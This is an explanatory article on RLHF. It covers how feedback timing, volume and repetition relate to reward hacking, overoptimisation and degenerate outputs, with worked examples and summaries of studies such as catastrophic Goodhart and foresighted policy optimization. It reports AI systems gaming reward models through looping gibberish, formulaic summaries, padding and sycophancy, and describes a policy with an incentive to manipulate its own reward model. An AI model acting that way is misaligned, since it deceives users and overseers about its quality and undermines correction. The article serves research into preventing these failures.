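# How the Timing, Amount and Repetition of Human Feedback in RLHF Affect Reward Hacking and Degenerate Outputs

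## How human feedback enters RLHF and what counts as a degenerate output

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) needs a reward function, a rule that turns behaviour into a number, and nobody knows how to write one for a good summary or a helpful reply. In RLHF, people compare outputs instead. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the first model then trains to score well on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to 2011 work on learning from preferences. It identifies the distinguishing feature of RLHF as an objective that people define and keep refining during training.

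The amount of refining varies a lot. Some developers gather every comparison before RL training begins, while others collect more from their labellers as the model changes. The choice matters because the reward model is only an estimate of what people want, based on a limited set of examples, and training favours whatever outputs score highest, including those the reward model overrates. Training can therefore improve the model or leave it answering every prompt with the same few nonsense words.

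### The training cycle

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output. Developers usually start with a policy already fine-tuned on human-written answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ran the rest of the cycle on Reddit posts. They sampled summaries of each post, asked labellers which of two was better, trained a reward model to predict their choices, and used reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. Labellers could then compare summaries from the improved policy. Repeating this cycle is called iterated RLHF.

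Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had labellers mark outputs out of ten in an earlier version of their system. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and the marks drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing policy's output. Comparisons avoid these problems, but Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. A comparison therefore gives the reward model information about outputs like the two the labeller saw, and much less about any others.

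The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score of output $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the probability is 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73. Comparisons can only ever pin down differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself and developers pick the zero point by convention. (Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero.)

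The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If two outputs score 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller preferred the higher-scoring output and 1.31 when the labeller preferred the other. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69 either way, the same as guessing. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of this loss in which labellers picked the best of four outputs. These judgements are noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of the four-way choices, while random picks would agree on 25%.

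Next comes the reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. If the score were the only target, the policy could drift into outputs quite unlike the reward model's training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\rho$, the model from which RL training starts:

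$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, output A scores 2.0, and the policy $\pi$ has made A 20 times as likely as it was under $\rho$. The log of 20 is 3.0, so the penalty is 0.3, leaving a reward of 1.7. Output B scores 3.0, but the policy has made it 72 billion times as likely. Ratios this large are possible because the ratios for the separate words of an output multiply. The log is 25, so the penalty is 2.5, leaving a reward of 0.5. Training therefore favours A, although the reward model scores B higher. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs, and its value in nats is the usual measure of how far training has moved the policy.

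Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. In some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only its style. However, the penalty protects little besides fluency. In one of their runs, a bug reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. The policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even from innocent prompts, because labellers had instructions to rate such text very low.

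The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each output a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The exponential magnifies scoring errors. At $\beta = 0.1$, an output that the reward model overrates by one point becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to the alternatives than it should be. Real runs can stop well short of this optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues found in their own runs, but training still favours outputs that the reward model overrates.

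Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns that formula round. Solving it for the score gives $\beta \log(\pi/\rho)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels in any comparison between two outputs to the same prompt. The policy's own log-ratio can therefore replace the score in the Bradley-Terry model, and the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

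Developers minimise this loss directly on the comparisons, which in basic DPO are a fixed set, without using a separate reward model or sampling from the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint still applies implicitly, through $\rho$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how overoptimisation would appear in this setting.

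### Offline, batched and online collection

Developers can schedule labelling around RL training in several ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what stays fixed.

| Collection | Whose outputs people compare | When comparisons arrive | Reward model during RL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | An earlier model's, often the reference policy's | All before RL training starts | Fixed throughout |
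| Batched | The latest policy's, at the start of each round | Between rounds | Fixed within a round, retrained between rounds |
| Online | The current policy's | Throughout RL training | Retrained as comparisons arrive |

Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting labels both offline and online. In the online runs, they set a schedule for the labels and paused the policy's training whenever labelling fell behind. The schedule was front-loaded, with three-quarters of the labels still outstanding at the start of training due by the halfway point. They trained the reward model once before RL began and 19 more times during it, starting over each time with all the labels collected so far.

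Even in these runs, the reward model stayed fixed between retrainings, so online and batched collection differ partly in degree. In batched collection, the policy finishes a full round of training against one frozen reward model before anyone judges its new outputs. Ziegler and colleagues came to favour this as a middle course, in part because it leaves more time to check the labellers' work.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure "offline", but they alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labelers and retraining on everything collected so far, which makes it batched collection. Each batch mixed the latest policy's summaries with summaries from the initial policy, human-written ones and various baselines.

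### Timing, volume and iteration

Timing here means which policy produced the outputs that people judged, and has little to do with calendar dates. Lambert describes contracts under which a data vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. If all six batches consist of outputs from the same version of the model, the amount of feedback grows but its timing stays the same. Iteration is the number of times developers have completed the whole loop of collecting feedback, retraining and optimising.

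In a real project, a second round of feedback usually changes several things at once. The outputs come from a newer policy, there are more comparisons, and the policy has been optimised further. If the model improves, the improvement alone does not show which change caused it.

Suppose a team collects 20,000 comparisons on the reference policy and then 20,000 more on each of the next two policies. A team that collects all 60,000 on the reference policy is a better control than one that stops after the first 20,000, because it has the same amount of data. This comparison still confounds timing with iteration, since the later policies exist only because of the earlier rounds. To separate the two, someone could fit one reward model to all 60,000 of the first team's comparisons and train once from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments contain part of this design.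 They used 60,000 labels both offline and online, which holds volume fixed, and also 15,000 and 30,000 labels online, which varies it.

The word "online" can mislead because PPO always generates new outputs from the current policy, whether or not labellers are still judging them. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million sampled outputs and used at most 60,000 human labels, so the reward model scored more than 30 outputs for every human judgement. Those two million outputs are fresh samples, meaning new text scored by a reward model that has learned nothing new from people in the meantime. A fresh judgement is a labeller's verdict on a new output, and it can change the reward model. If the reward model overrates flattery, each fresh sample is another opportunity for training to reinforce it, while fresh judgements give labellers a chance to mark it down.

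"On-policy" has the same ambiguity. In reinforcement learning, it means that the data for an update came from the most recent version of the policy. Lambert notes that people use it more loosely for preference data, to mean comparisons between outputs of the current family of models.

### Reward hacking, overoptimisation and degenerate outputs

Reward hacking means gaining reward through behaviour that the people giving feedback did not want. The idea is older than chatbots, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that collect intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Another example is a Pong-playing agent that kept rallies going endlessly.

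Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard picture, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true human preference levels off or drops, though strictly only the drop counts. Writers often conflate overoptimisation with reward hacking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the terms as names for one problem, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat overoptimisation as a special case of reward hacking.

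Detecting overoptimisation requires measuring true quality at many points in training, and collecting that many human labels costs too much. Gao and colleagues instead used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" model, treating its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. They could then score the results with the gold model at any point for almost no cost. In such an experiment, a fresh judgement is a new label from the gold model.

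The gold model always marked its higher-scoring output as preferred, so its labels had none of the inconsistency of human labels. More seriously, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, human labellers sometimes choose outputs that only appear to be what they want. An experiment that treats the labels as correct cannot detect that kind of error.

A degenerate output is one that training has reduced to a repetitive, incoherent, copied or formulaic pattern. The term describes form, so a reader can often spot one from the text alone. Language models can also repeat themselves because of the method used to pick words from them, but that is a different fault and involves no reward. Degenerate outputs overlap heavily, but not completely, with the other two failures.

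Looping text is the crudest kind of degenerate output. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the KL penalty to write cheerful continuations of stories, using a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. For three unrelated excerpts, the policy produced the same gibberish, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly", and the classifier rated such text 99.97% positive. Nobody wanted this text, so it is an example of reward hacking as well as degenerate output. However, there was no measured overoptimisation, because the experiment defined quality as the classifier's score, which ended very high.

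The stock phrases in Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimised summaries fit all three descriptions. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a wish to take up gymnastics all followed much the same template, in which somebody "stubbornly" does something, a run of question marks follows, and the text often ends with "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but at this level of optimisation labellers' preference for them had fallen far below what the reward model predicted.

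Padding is a milder problem, in which the policy writes a very long answer where a short one would have been better. Gao and colleagues report seeing this in optimised policies, and Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias that could cause it. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The policy trained under this sort of bias had still improved. Correcting for length lowered its win rate against human-written summaries by about five percentage points, to around 65%. Some of its reward may have come from length alone, though a longer summary can also be a better one, so this might be a small amount of reward hacking while true quality was still rising.

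Other cases depend on the standard used or on how many outputs are examined. Labellers liked the summariser that copied whole sentences from its source, so whether it hacked the reward depends on whether it is judged by their choices or by the researchers' intentions. Loss of variety can be impossible to detect from a single output. If a model tells the same decent joke every time it is asked for one, the problem shows only when several of its responses are compared.

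Sycophancy is at the other end of the range, where reward hacking produces well-formed text. Lambert defines it as over-agreeing with a user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even at the expense of truth. A sycophantic reply to someone with a mistaken idea about a medicine can be fluent, specific to the question and unlike any other reply the model has given, so a search for repeated phrases would not flag it. The reward model's high score for such a reply may not even be a statistical error, because if labellers tend to choose the answer that agrees with them, the score correctly predicts their choice.

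## Theory of why old feedback fails and when new feedback corrects it

RL training changes what the policy produces, but existing human comparisons stay the same. This mismatch is the main theoretical reason to collect new feedback. The reasoning is strong when labellers judge the new outputs correctly and the reward model can fit their judgements. If either condition fails, another round of feedback can leave an error in place or make it worse.

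### How training finds the reward model's errors

The reward model's loss has one term per comparison, so it doesn't directly constrain an output's score if nobody has compared that output or anything like it. The reward model still scores the output by extrapolating from features of the outputs people did compare, and the score can be far too high or far too low. This hardly matters before RL training starts, because the reference policy almost never produces such an output.

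RL training then raises the probability of whatever scores well, whether the score comes from quality or from error. Underrated outputs become rarer, which wastes an opportunity but does little other harm. The greater problem is that overrated outputs become more common, and this can happen even when the reward model's errors average zero. Suppose its errors on 1,000 unfamiliar kinds of output are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The largest overestimate will typically be about 3.2 points, which at $\beta = 0.5$ is enough to inflate that output's weight in the optimal policy about 600 times.

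The reward model's errors tend to be small where comparisons are plentiful, so its largest overestimates mostly lie where comparisons are scarce. Training pushes the policy towards those overestimates. As the policy moves further, the old comparisons become less informative about its current outputs. Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the reward model was fitted to data from one distribution but now scores outputs from another.

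### A worked example

Suppose a reference policy responds to a prompt with a plain answer with probability 0.9, a polished answer with probability 0.0999, and looping text, which keeps repeating a few polished phrases, with probability 0.0001. Labellers compare 1,000 pairs of its outputs. About 180 pairs compare a polished answer with a plain one, which is plenty to show that people mildly prefer polish. On average, only about 0.2 pairs compare looping text with something else, so there is an 82% chance that none do.

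Now suppose the reward model scores plain answers 0, polished answers 1 and looping text 5, because it has learned to give credit for polished phrases and the loop is full of them. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the share of looping text is

$$\frac{0.0001\,e^{10}}{0.9\,e^{0} + 0.0999\,e^{2} + 0.0001\,e^{10}} = \frac{2.20}{0.90 + 0.74 + 2.20} \approx 57\%.$$

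With the KL penalty applied throughout, the average score rises from 0.1 to 3.1. If labellers would really rate the loop −3, average quality falls from 0.1 to −1.5.

If labellers compare another 1,000 pairs from the new policy, about 490 will pair looping text with other text. The reward model predicts that people will choose the loop in about 483 of these. If the loop is actually worth −3, they will choose it in about 17. Getting that many informative pairs from the reference policy would have taken about 2.4 million comparisons. More feedback on old outputs could also help, since 60,000 comparisons would contain about 12 pairs with the loop, possibly enough to correct this one error. But a real policy has an enormous number of rare outputs, and developers do not know in advance which of them the reward model overrates. Comparing the new policy's outputs concentrates the labelling on the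 overrated text that training has made common.

If the new comparisons lower the loop's score to −3 and developers optimise again from the original reference policy, they get the results in the table.

| Policy | Plain | Polished | Looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| Optimum when the loop scores 5 | 23% | 19% | 57% |
| Optimum when the loop scores −3 | 55% | 45% | about 1 in 6.6 million |

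Some developers measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original model, so the next round starts with 57% looping text. The corrected score still reduces this to about 0.09%, but that is nine times the rate in the original model.

New feedback does not correct the score if labellers like the loop too. Suppose they choose it as often as a score of 5 would predict. The new comparisons then match the old score, and repeating the optimisation from the original reference policy gives 57% looping text again. If the optimisation instead measures the penalty from the latest policy, the loop's share rises to 99.99%. Less crude failures, such as fluent errors, can mislead labellers in the same way.

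Once 99.99% of the policy's outputs are loops, it would be too late for labellers to correct it by changing their preferences. Nearly every pair would contain two loops, and only about 0.3 of the next 1,000 pairs would include anything else. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that errors accumulate and become hard to correct once the policy no longer generates diverse alternatives. Mixed batches like those of Stiennon and colleagues give some protection, because labellers always have something other than loops to compare.

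### Errors that no amount of old data will remove

In the example so far, the reward model can fit whatever labellers choose. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences on every output. Its best fit is a compromise that depends on which outputs are common in its training data. RLHF may then miss the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons and RL training.

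A very limited reward model, which can only count polished phrases and multiply the count by a single weight, shows why old feedback fails. Plain answers contain no polished phrases, polished answers contain one and loops contain five. If developers collect comparisons only on the reference policy's outputs, the best weight is about 0.97 however many they collect, because pairs of plain and polished answers outnumber pairs with a loop by about 900 to one. A loop therefore scores about 4.9.

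Fitting the weight to the new policy's outputs instead gives about −0.64. The loop now scores −3.2, which is close to right, but polished answers wrongly score below plain ones. Optimising against this reward model produces 97% plain answers and almost no loops. If a developer then kept only the newest comparisons, those would cover only plain and polished answers, and the weight would return to about 1. The policy would go back to looping, even though every label in the cycle is correct.

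The paper's remedy is importance weighting, which counts an old comparison more heavily if the current policy is more likely than the old one to produce its outputs. This needs no new labels, but it can only reweight comparisons that exist. In the example, a looping output would get a weight of more than 5,000, but there would probably be no comparison to apply it to.

### What coverage results prove

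Coverage is a way of measuring how thin the data are. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it to compare DPO with RLHF that trains a separate reward model. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a finite constant $C$ such that, for every policy $\pi$, prompt $x$ and output $y$,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

In the worked example, a policy that always loops has a ratio of 1/0.0001, so $C$ is 10,000. For texts hundreds of words long, $C$ would be enormous. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

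Both guarantees bound how far $J$, the expected true score minus the KL penalty, falls short of its best possible value. If the learned scores have average squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's outputs, the shortfall is at most of order $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for RLHF. $C_{\text{local}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{global}}$ and can be far smaller.

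Song and colleagues also show that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Their counterexample has three possible outputs, of which the reference policy produces only two. DPO's loss does not change if its implicit scores for those two are both 0.05 too low. With $\beta = 0.5$, each of the two then has 90.5% of the probability it should have. Probabilities must sum to one, so the missing 9.5% goes to the third output, about which the data contain no information. RLHF avoids this because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, and the third output would incur an infinite penalty.

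The result is weaker than it may sound. The shortfall in the counterexample is infinite because $J$ includes the KL penalty, and the third output might be good. RLHF's guarantee also requires an upper limit on the reward model's scores, though developers often impose one by clipping or normalising them. With that limit, the guarantee holds for policies within $2R/\beta$ nats of the reference policy, where $R$ is the largest score the reward model can give.

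In the worked example, $R$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the limit is 20 nats. A policy that produces only loops is 9.2 nats from the reference policy, well within that limit. Local coverage is therefore no better than global coverage, and the bound is roughly 800 points, too loose to be useful. But the average squared error on the reference policy's outputs is only 0.0064, so a developer checking the reward model on held-out old comparisons would see nothing wrong.

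In this work, "online" means using fresh samples from the current policy. Both methods learn from the same set of old comparisons, and Song and colleagues leave methods that collect new preference labels to future work. Their theorems therefore support sampling from the current policy but do not establish whether people should judge those samples.

Their own test of Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) fits this reading. HyPO keeps DPO's loss on the old comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. In their 2024 experiments on Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. HyPO used no new preference labels, so the gain cannot have come from correcting the old ones. The win rate was still below published results for PPO.

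### Why a KL penalty can fail

The KL divergence is an average of log probability ratios, so it can be small even when one ratio is enormous. If a policy produces a particular output 1% of the time, that output can be $e^{100}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy while the KL divergence is only about one nat. This is harmless unless some outputs that are rare under the reference policy score high enough to justify the added divergence.

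*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether they do depends on the tail of the reward model's errors, where an error is the difference between an output's score and its true quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{tx}\Pr(X > x)$ goes to infinity as $x$ grows, for every $t > 0$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are not.

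Their proof takes all outputs that score above some threshold $t$ and raises their combined probability to $c/t$. However high the threshold, this adds about $c$ or more to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, this quantity shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The table gives its value for $c = 10$ and two invented distributions of scores under the reference policy. The chance of a score above $x$ is $x^{-3}$ in the heavy-tailed distribution and $e^{-x}$ in the light-tailed one.

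| Threshold | Share of outputs moved above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.67 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The policy in every row raises the average score by about 10 points or more. With the heavy tail, the policy in the bottom row does so while staying almost identical to the reference policy. If the extreme scores come from errors, true quality may not improve at all, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

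The usual argument for new feedback doesn't fit this case well. Online collection exposes a loop that makes up 57% of outputs, but the policy in the bottom row exploits the reward model in only one output out of 100,000, so a thousand new pairs would contain about 0.02 examples on average. Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail and so prevents this particular failure, but the worked example shows that a maximum score of 5 can still be high enough to do damage.

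The theorem shows that such policies exist, but RL training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that an ordinary KL penalty would more often let both reward and divergence grow, possibly along with quality. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence. A policy that has reached the cap can still raise its average score by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its ordinary answers get worse.

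When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the result reverses, and weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. This is because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula for the optimal policy splits into one factor for quality and another for error. Since quality and error are independent, selecting for error does not change the distribution of quality.

In practice, error and quality are probably not independent. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which errors occur only in outputs of middling quality and average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then always belong to middling outputs, so strong selection for high scores leaves average quality no better than before. They suspect that a dependence of this kind explains the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues measured.

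In 2024, they also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores were close to normally distributed on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, but its results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A search for adversarial strings found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Producing that string 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore appear light-tailed, although no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of possible texts.

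### The policy's influence on its own reward model

When developers retrain the reward model on the policy's outputs, the policy affects the scores it will later receive. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes its best response. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and its parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ are the best fit to labels on the policy's outputs. The leader's objective is

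$$F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)),$$

where $J$ here means the reward model's average score minus the KL penalty.

Changing $\theta$ affects this objective in two ways, so the gradient splits into two terms:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{parameter steering}}.$$

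The policy gradient makes high-scoring outputs more likely under the current reward model. The steering term accounts for how the new outputs will change the reward model at the next retraining, and how that change will affect the policy's scores. PPO and similar algorithms compute only the policy gradient, as though the reward model would never change, and Gauthier and colleagues call such training myopic.

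To calculate the steering term, they use influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how far a model's fitted parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. With $L$ for the reward model's loss and $\ell$ for its loss on one output,

$$I(x,y) = -\big[\nabla^2_{\phi} L\big]^{-1} \nabla_\phi\, \ell(x,y).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which the example pulls the parameters, and the inverse matrix reflects how strongly the rest of the data constrain them. Maximising $F$ is then equivalent to ordinary RL with an adjusted score, $r(x,y) + \langle \bar g, I(x,y)\rangle$, where $\bar g$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the policy's average score fastest.

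They expect training without the adjustment to lead to "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model, retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces those errors, and both drift away from what people want. They argue that a policy trained with the adjustment would correct itself, since it would account for retraining lowering inflated scores. The mathematics does not guarantee this, because if lowering one output's score happens to raise the scores of many others, the exact adjustment rewards the policy for producing the overrated output. Maximising future score therefore gives the policy an incentive to manipulate the reward model as well as an incentive to avoid outputs whose scores retraining will lower.

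Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), uses a simpler adjustment that always penalises overestimates. It considers only how training on an output would change that output's own score. For a reward model trained by squared error against the true quality $q$, the adjustment is

$$-\big(r(x,y) - q(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2.$$

An overrated output loses points and an underrated one gains them, in proportion to how easily training can change the score. For the loop, with $r = 5$ and $q = -3$, the bracket is 8. If the remaining factors multiply to 1, the adjusted score is 5 − 8 = −3, which equals the loop's true quality.

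The first version requires knowing the true quality, and anyone who knew that could train on it directly. A second version, lookahead FPO, instead estimates the error by comparing two successive reward models. If retraining has just lowered an output's score, the earlier model was probably overrating it, and the policy should avoid it. For pairwise comparisons, the same calculation uses the gap between the scores of two outputs.

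### How they tested it

In the simplest test, the policy chooses a point in 50 dimensions instead of generating text. Only three of the dimensions affect true quality, which has a single sharp peak. A linear reward model is used to predict this quality, but no linear function can represent a peak. Over 300 rounds, the standard policy drifted into the 47 irrelevant dimensions and its true quality fell, while FPO ended close to the peak.

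They also prove that, in an idealised linear case, each retraining changes the size of the reward model's weights but never their direction. The policy therefore moves along a fixed line and, under their conditions, stops beyond the best point on it. Without weight decay (a routine pull of the reward model's weights towards zero), the policy stops at an output that the reward model scores exactly right. Fresh judgements of that output then give the reward model nothing to correct, even though much better outputs exist.

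Another test used 10 dimensions, and its reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each of 4,000 rounds added five newly labelled samples to a store of the latest 50. Standard training first improved and then drifted away from the best point, while FPO reached it. The pattern held across five random seeds. FPO had access to the true quality in both of these tests.

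The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt. Standard training then updated the policy to make the answer with the highest reward-model score more likely, and FPO did the same for the answer with the highest adjusted score. A frozen copy of the same Llama model supplied the preferences, which were used to train only the last layer of the reward model.

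Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The version of FPO with access to the frozen model's preferences beat standard training 440 to 256, with 121 ties. Lookahead FPO won 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

The larger margin is an unfair measure of the method, because that version used preference information when choosing answers and standard training did not. Lookahead is the fairer comparison, and its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test on a single training run, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so there was no obvious loss of general ability.

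The experiment's measure of "true quality" was also odd. It was based on the probability that a frozen Llama model assigned to an answer, so a high rating mainly meant that the answer resembled that model's own writing. Language models often assign high probability to repetition once it has started, so this measure might even favor looping text. The published results compare the trained policies with one another but not with the starting model, so they don't show whether FPO improved the model or only limited the damage from training.

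### When new feedback reinforces an error

Gauthier and colleagues' account of collapse appears to contradict the worked example, in which retraining on the policy's outputs fixed the problem. Their labels always match their measure of true quality, so labelling errors cannot explain the difference. The collapse depends on their assumption that the reward model cannot represent true quality across the outputs it has to score. Fitting the model to one region of outputs then distorts its scores in another, as happened with the single weight for polished phrases.

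Their follow-up experiments support this reading. They repeated the 10-dimensional test with standard training and enlarged the reward model from 32 to 256 units per layer, which largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping the small reward model but training it on every sample collected also brought the policy near the best point. Increasing the store of recent samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. Standard training ignored the steering term in all these runs, so ignoring it is not enough to cause collapse. In the language-model test, only the reward model's last layer could learn, which is close to the conditions where collapse was most likely in their small experiments.

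If labellers also wrongly prefer the loop, a larger reward model would not help, because it would learn their preference more accurately. Keeping all the old comparisons would not help either, since almost none of them include a loop.

Even with reliable labels and a capable reward model, one correction may not be enough. Gauthier and colleagues describe a policy that has already moved on to another overrated kind of output by the time retraining corrects the last one. Each round of feedback then fixes a real error but arrives too late to prevent the next. The theory gives no estimate of how many rounds this can continue, though *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) measures overoptimisation from round to round with simulated labellers.

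## Experiments in games and simulated robotics

The claim that people need to keep giving feedback during training comes from experiments on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017 and 2018. Games are useful for these experiments because they keep score. Researchers can hide the score from the agent (a policy that acts in a game or simulation), train it on comparisons alone, and then use the score to check whether its play improved or only its predicted reward did.

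### Labels from the start of training only

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight robotics tasks in a physics simulator and on seven Atari games. Labellers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of play, and the sum of a clip's rewards replaces the single score in the Bradley-Terry model.

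Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the agent played and learned by RL to increase its predicted reward. The second picked pairs of clips from that play and sent them to a labeller, and the third kept fitting the reward model to the labeller's comparisons. No process waited for the others, so feedback was collected online and the agent's reward changed as it learned.

Labels arrived fastest at the beginning. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained, randomly initialised policy. After $T$ frames of training, the labelling rate was then

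$$\text{rate} \propto \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000},$$

which is half the starting rate after 2 million frames and a third after 4 million. Atari runs began with 500 comparisons and used 5 million in place of 2 million. Christiano and colleagues call this label annealing. It gives the reward model a reasonable start but saves some labels for situations that the agent reaches only later. On Atari, they also trained the reward model on just the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would still carry weight late in a run.

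*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* tested whether later labels mattered by training a version that used only comparisons collected at the beginning of training. A simulated labeller compared pairs of clips, always choosing the one with the higher true reward and declaring a tie if the rewards were equal. The robotics results average five runs with 700 labels each. The Atari results average three runs with 5,500 labels each, or 5,000 in the version without later labels.

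The amount of feedback was therefore nearly constant, and only its timing changed much. The version with only early feedback still did poorly. A shortage of labels alone does not explain this, because 700 labels spread through training were enough for the robotics agents to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute the poor performance to distribution shift, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward.

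Pong is their clearest example. A player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and loses a point by missing it. Some agents trained on early labels learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. A likely reason is that an untrained player misses constantly and hardly ever scores, so its clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little that scoring is good. If the reward model gives −1 for a miss and 0 for everything else, an endless rally earns as much reward as winning.

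This differs from the looping text in the worked example, which the reward model overrated. Here the rally's score is about right, and the error is that winning a point scores too low. An underrated behaviour can evidently do more harm than a missed opportunity would suggest, since what remains may be degenerate. (Even so, an agent that rallies forever plays far better than one that misses every ball.)

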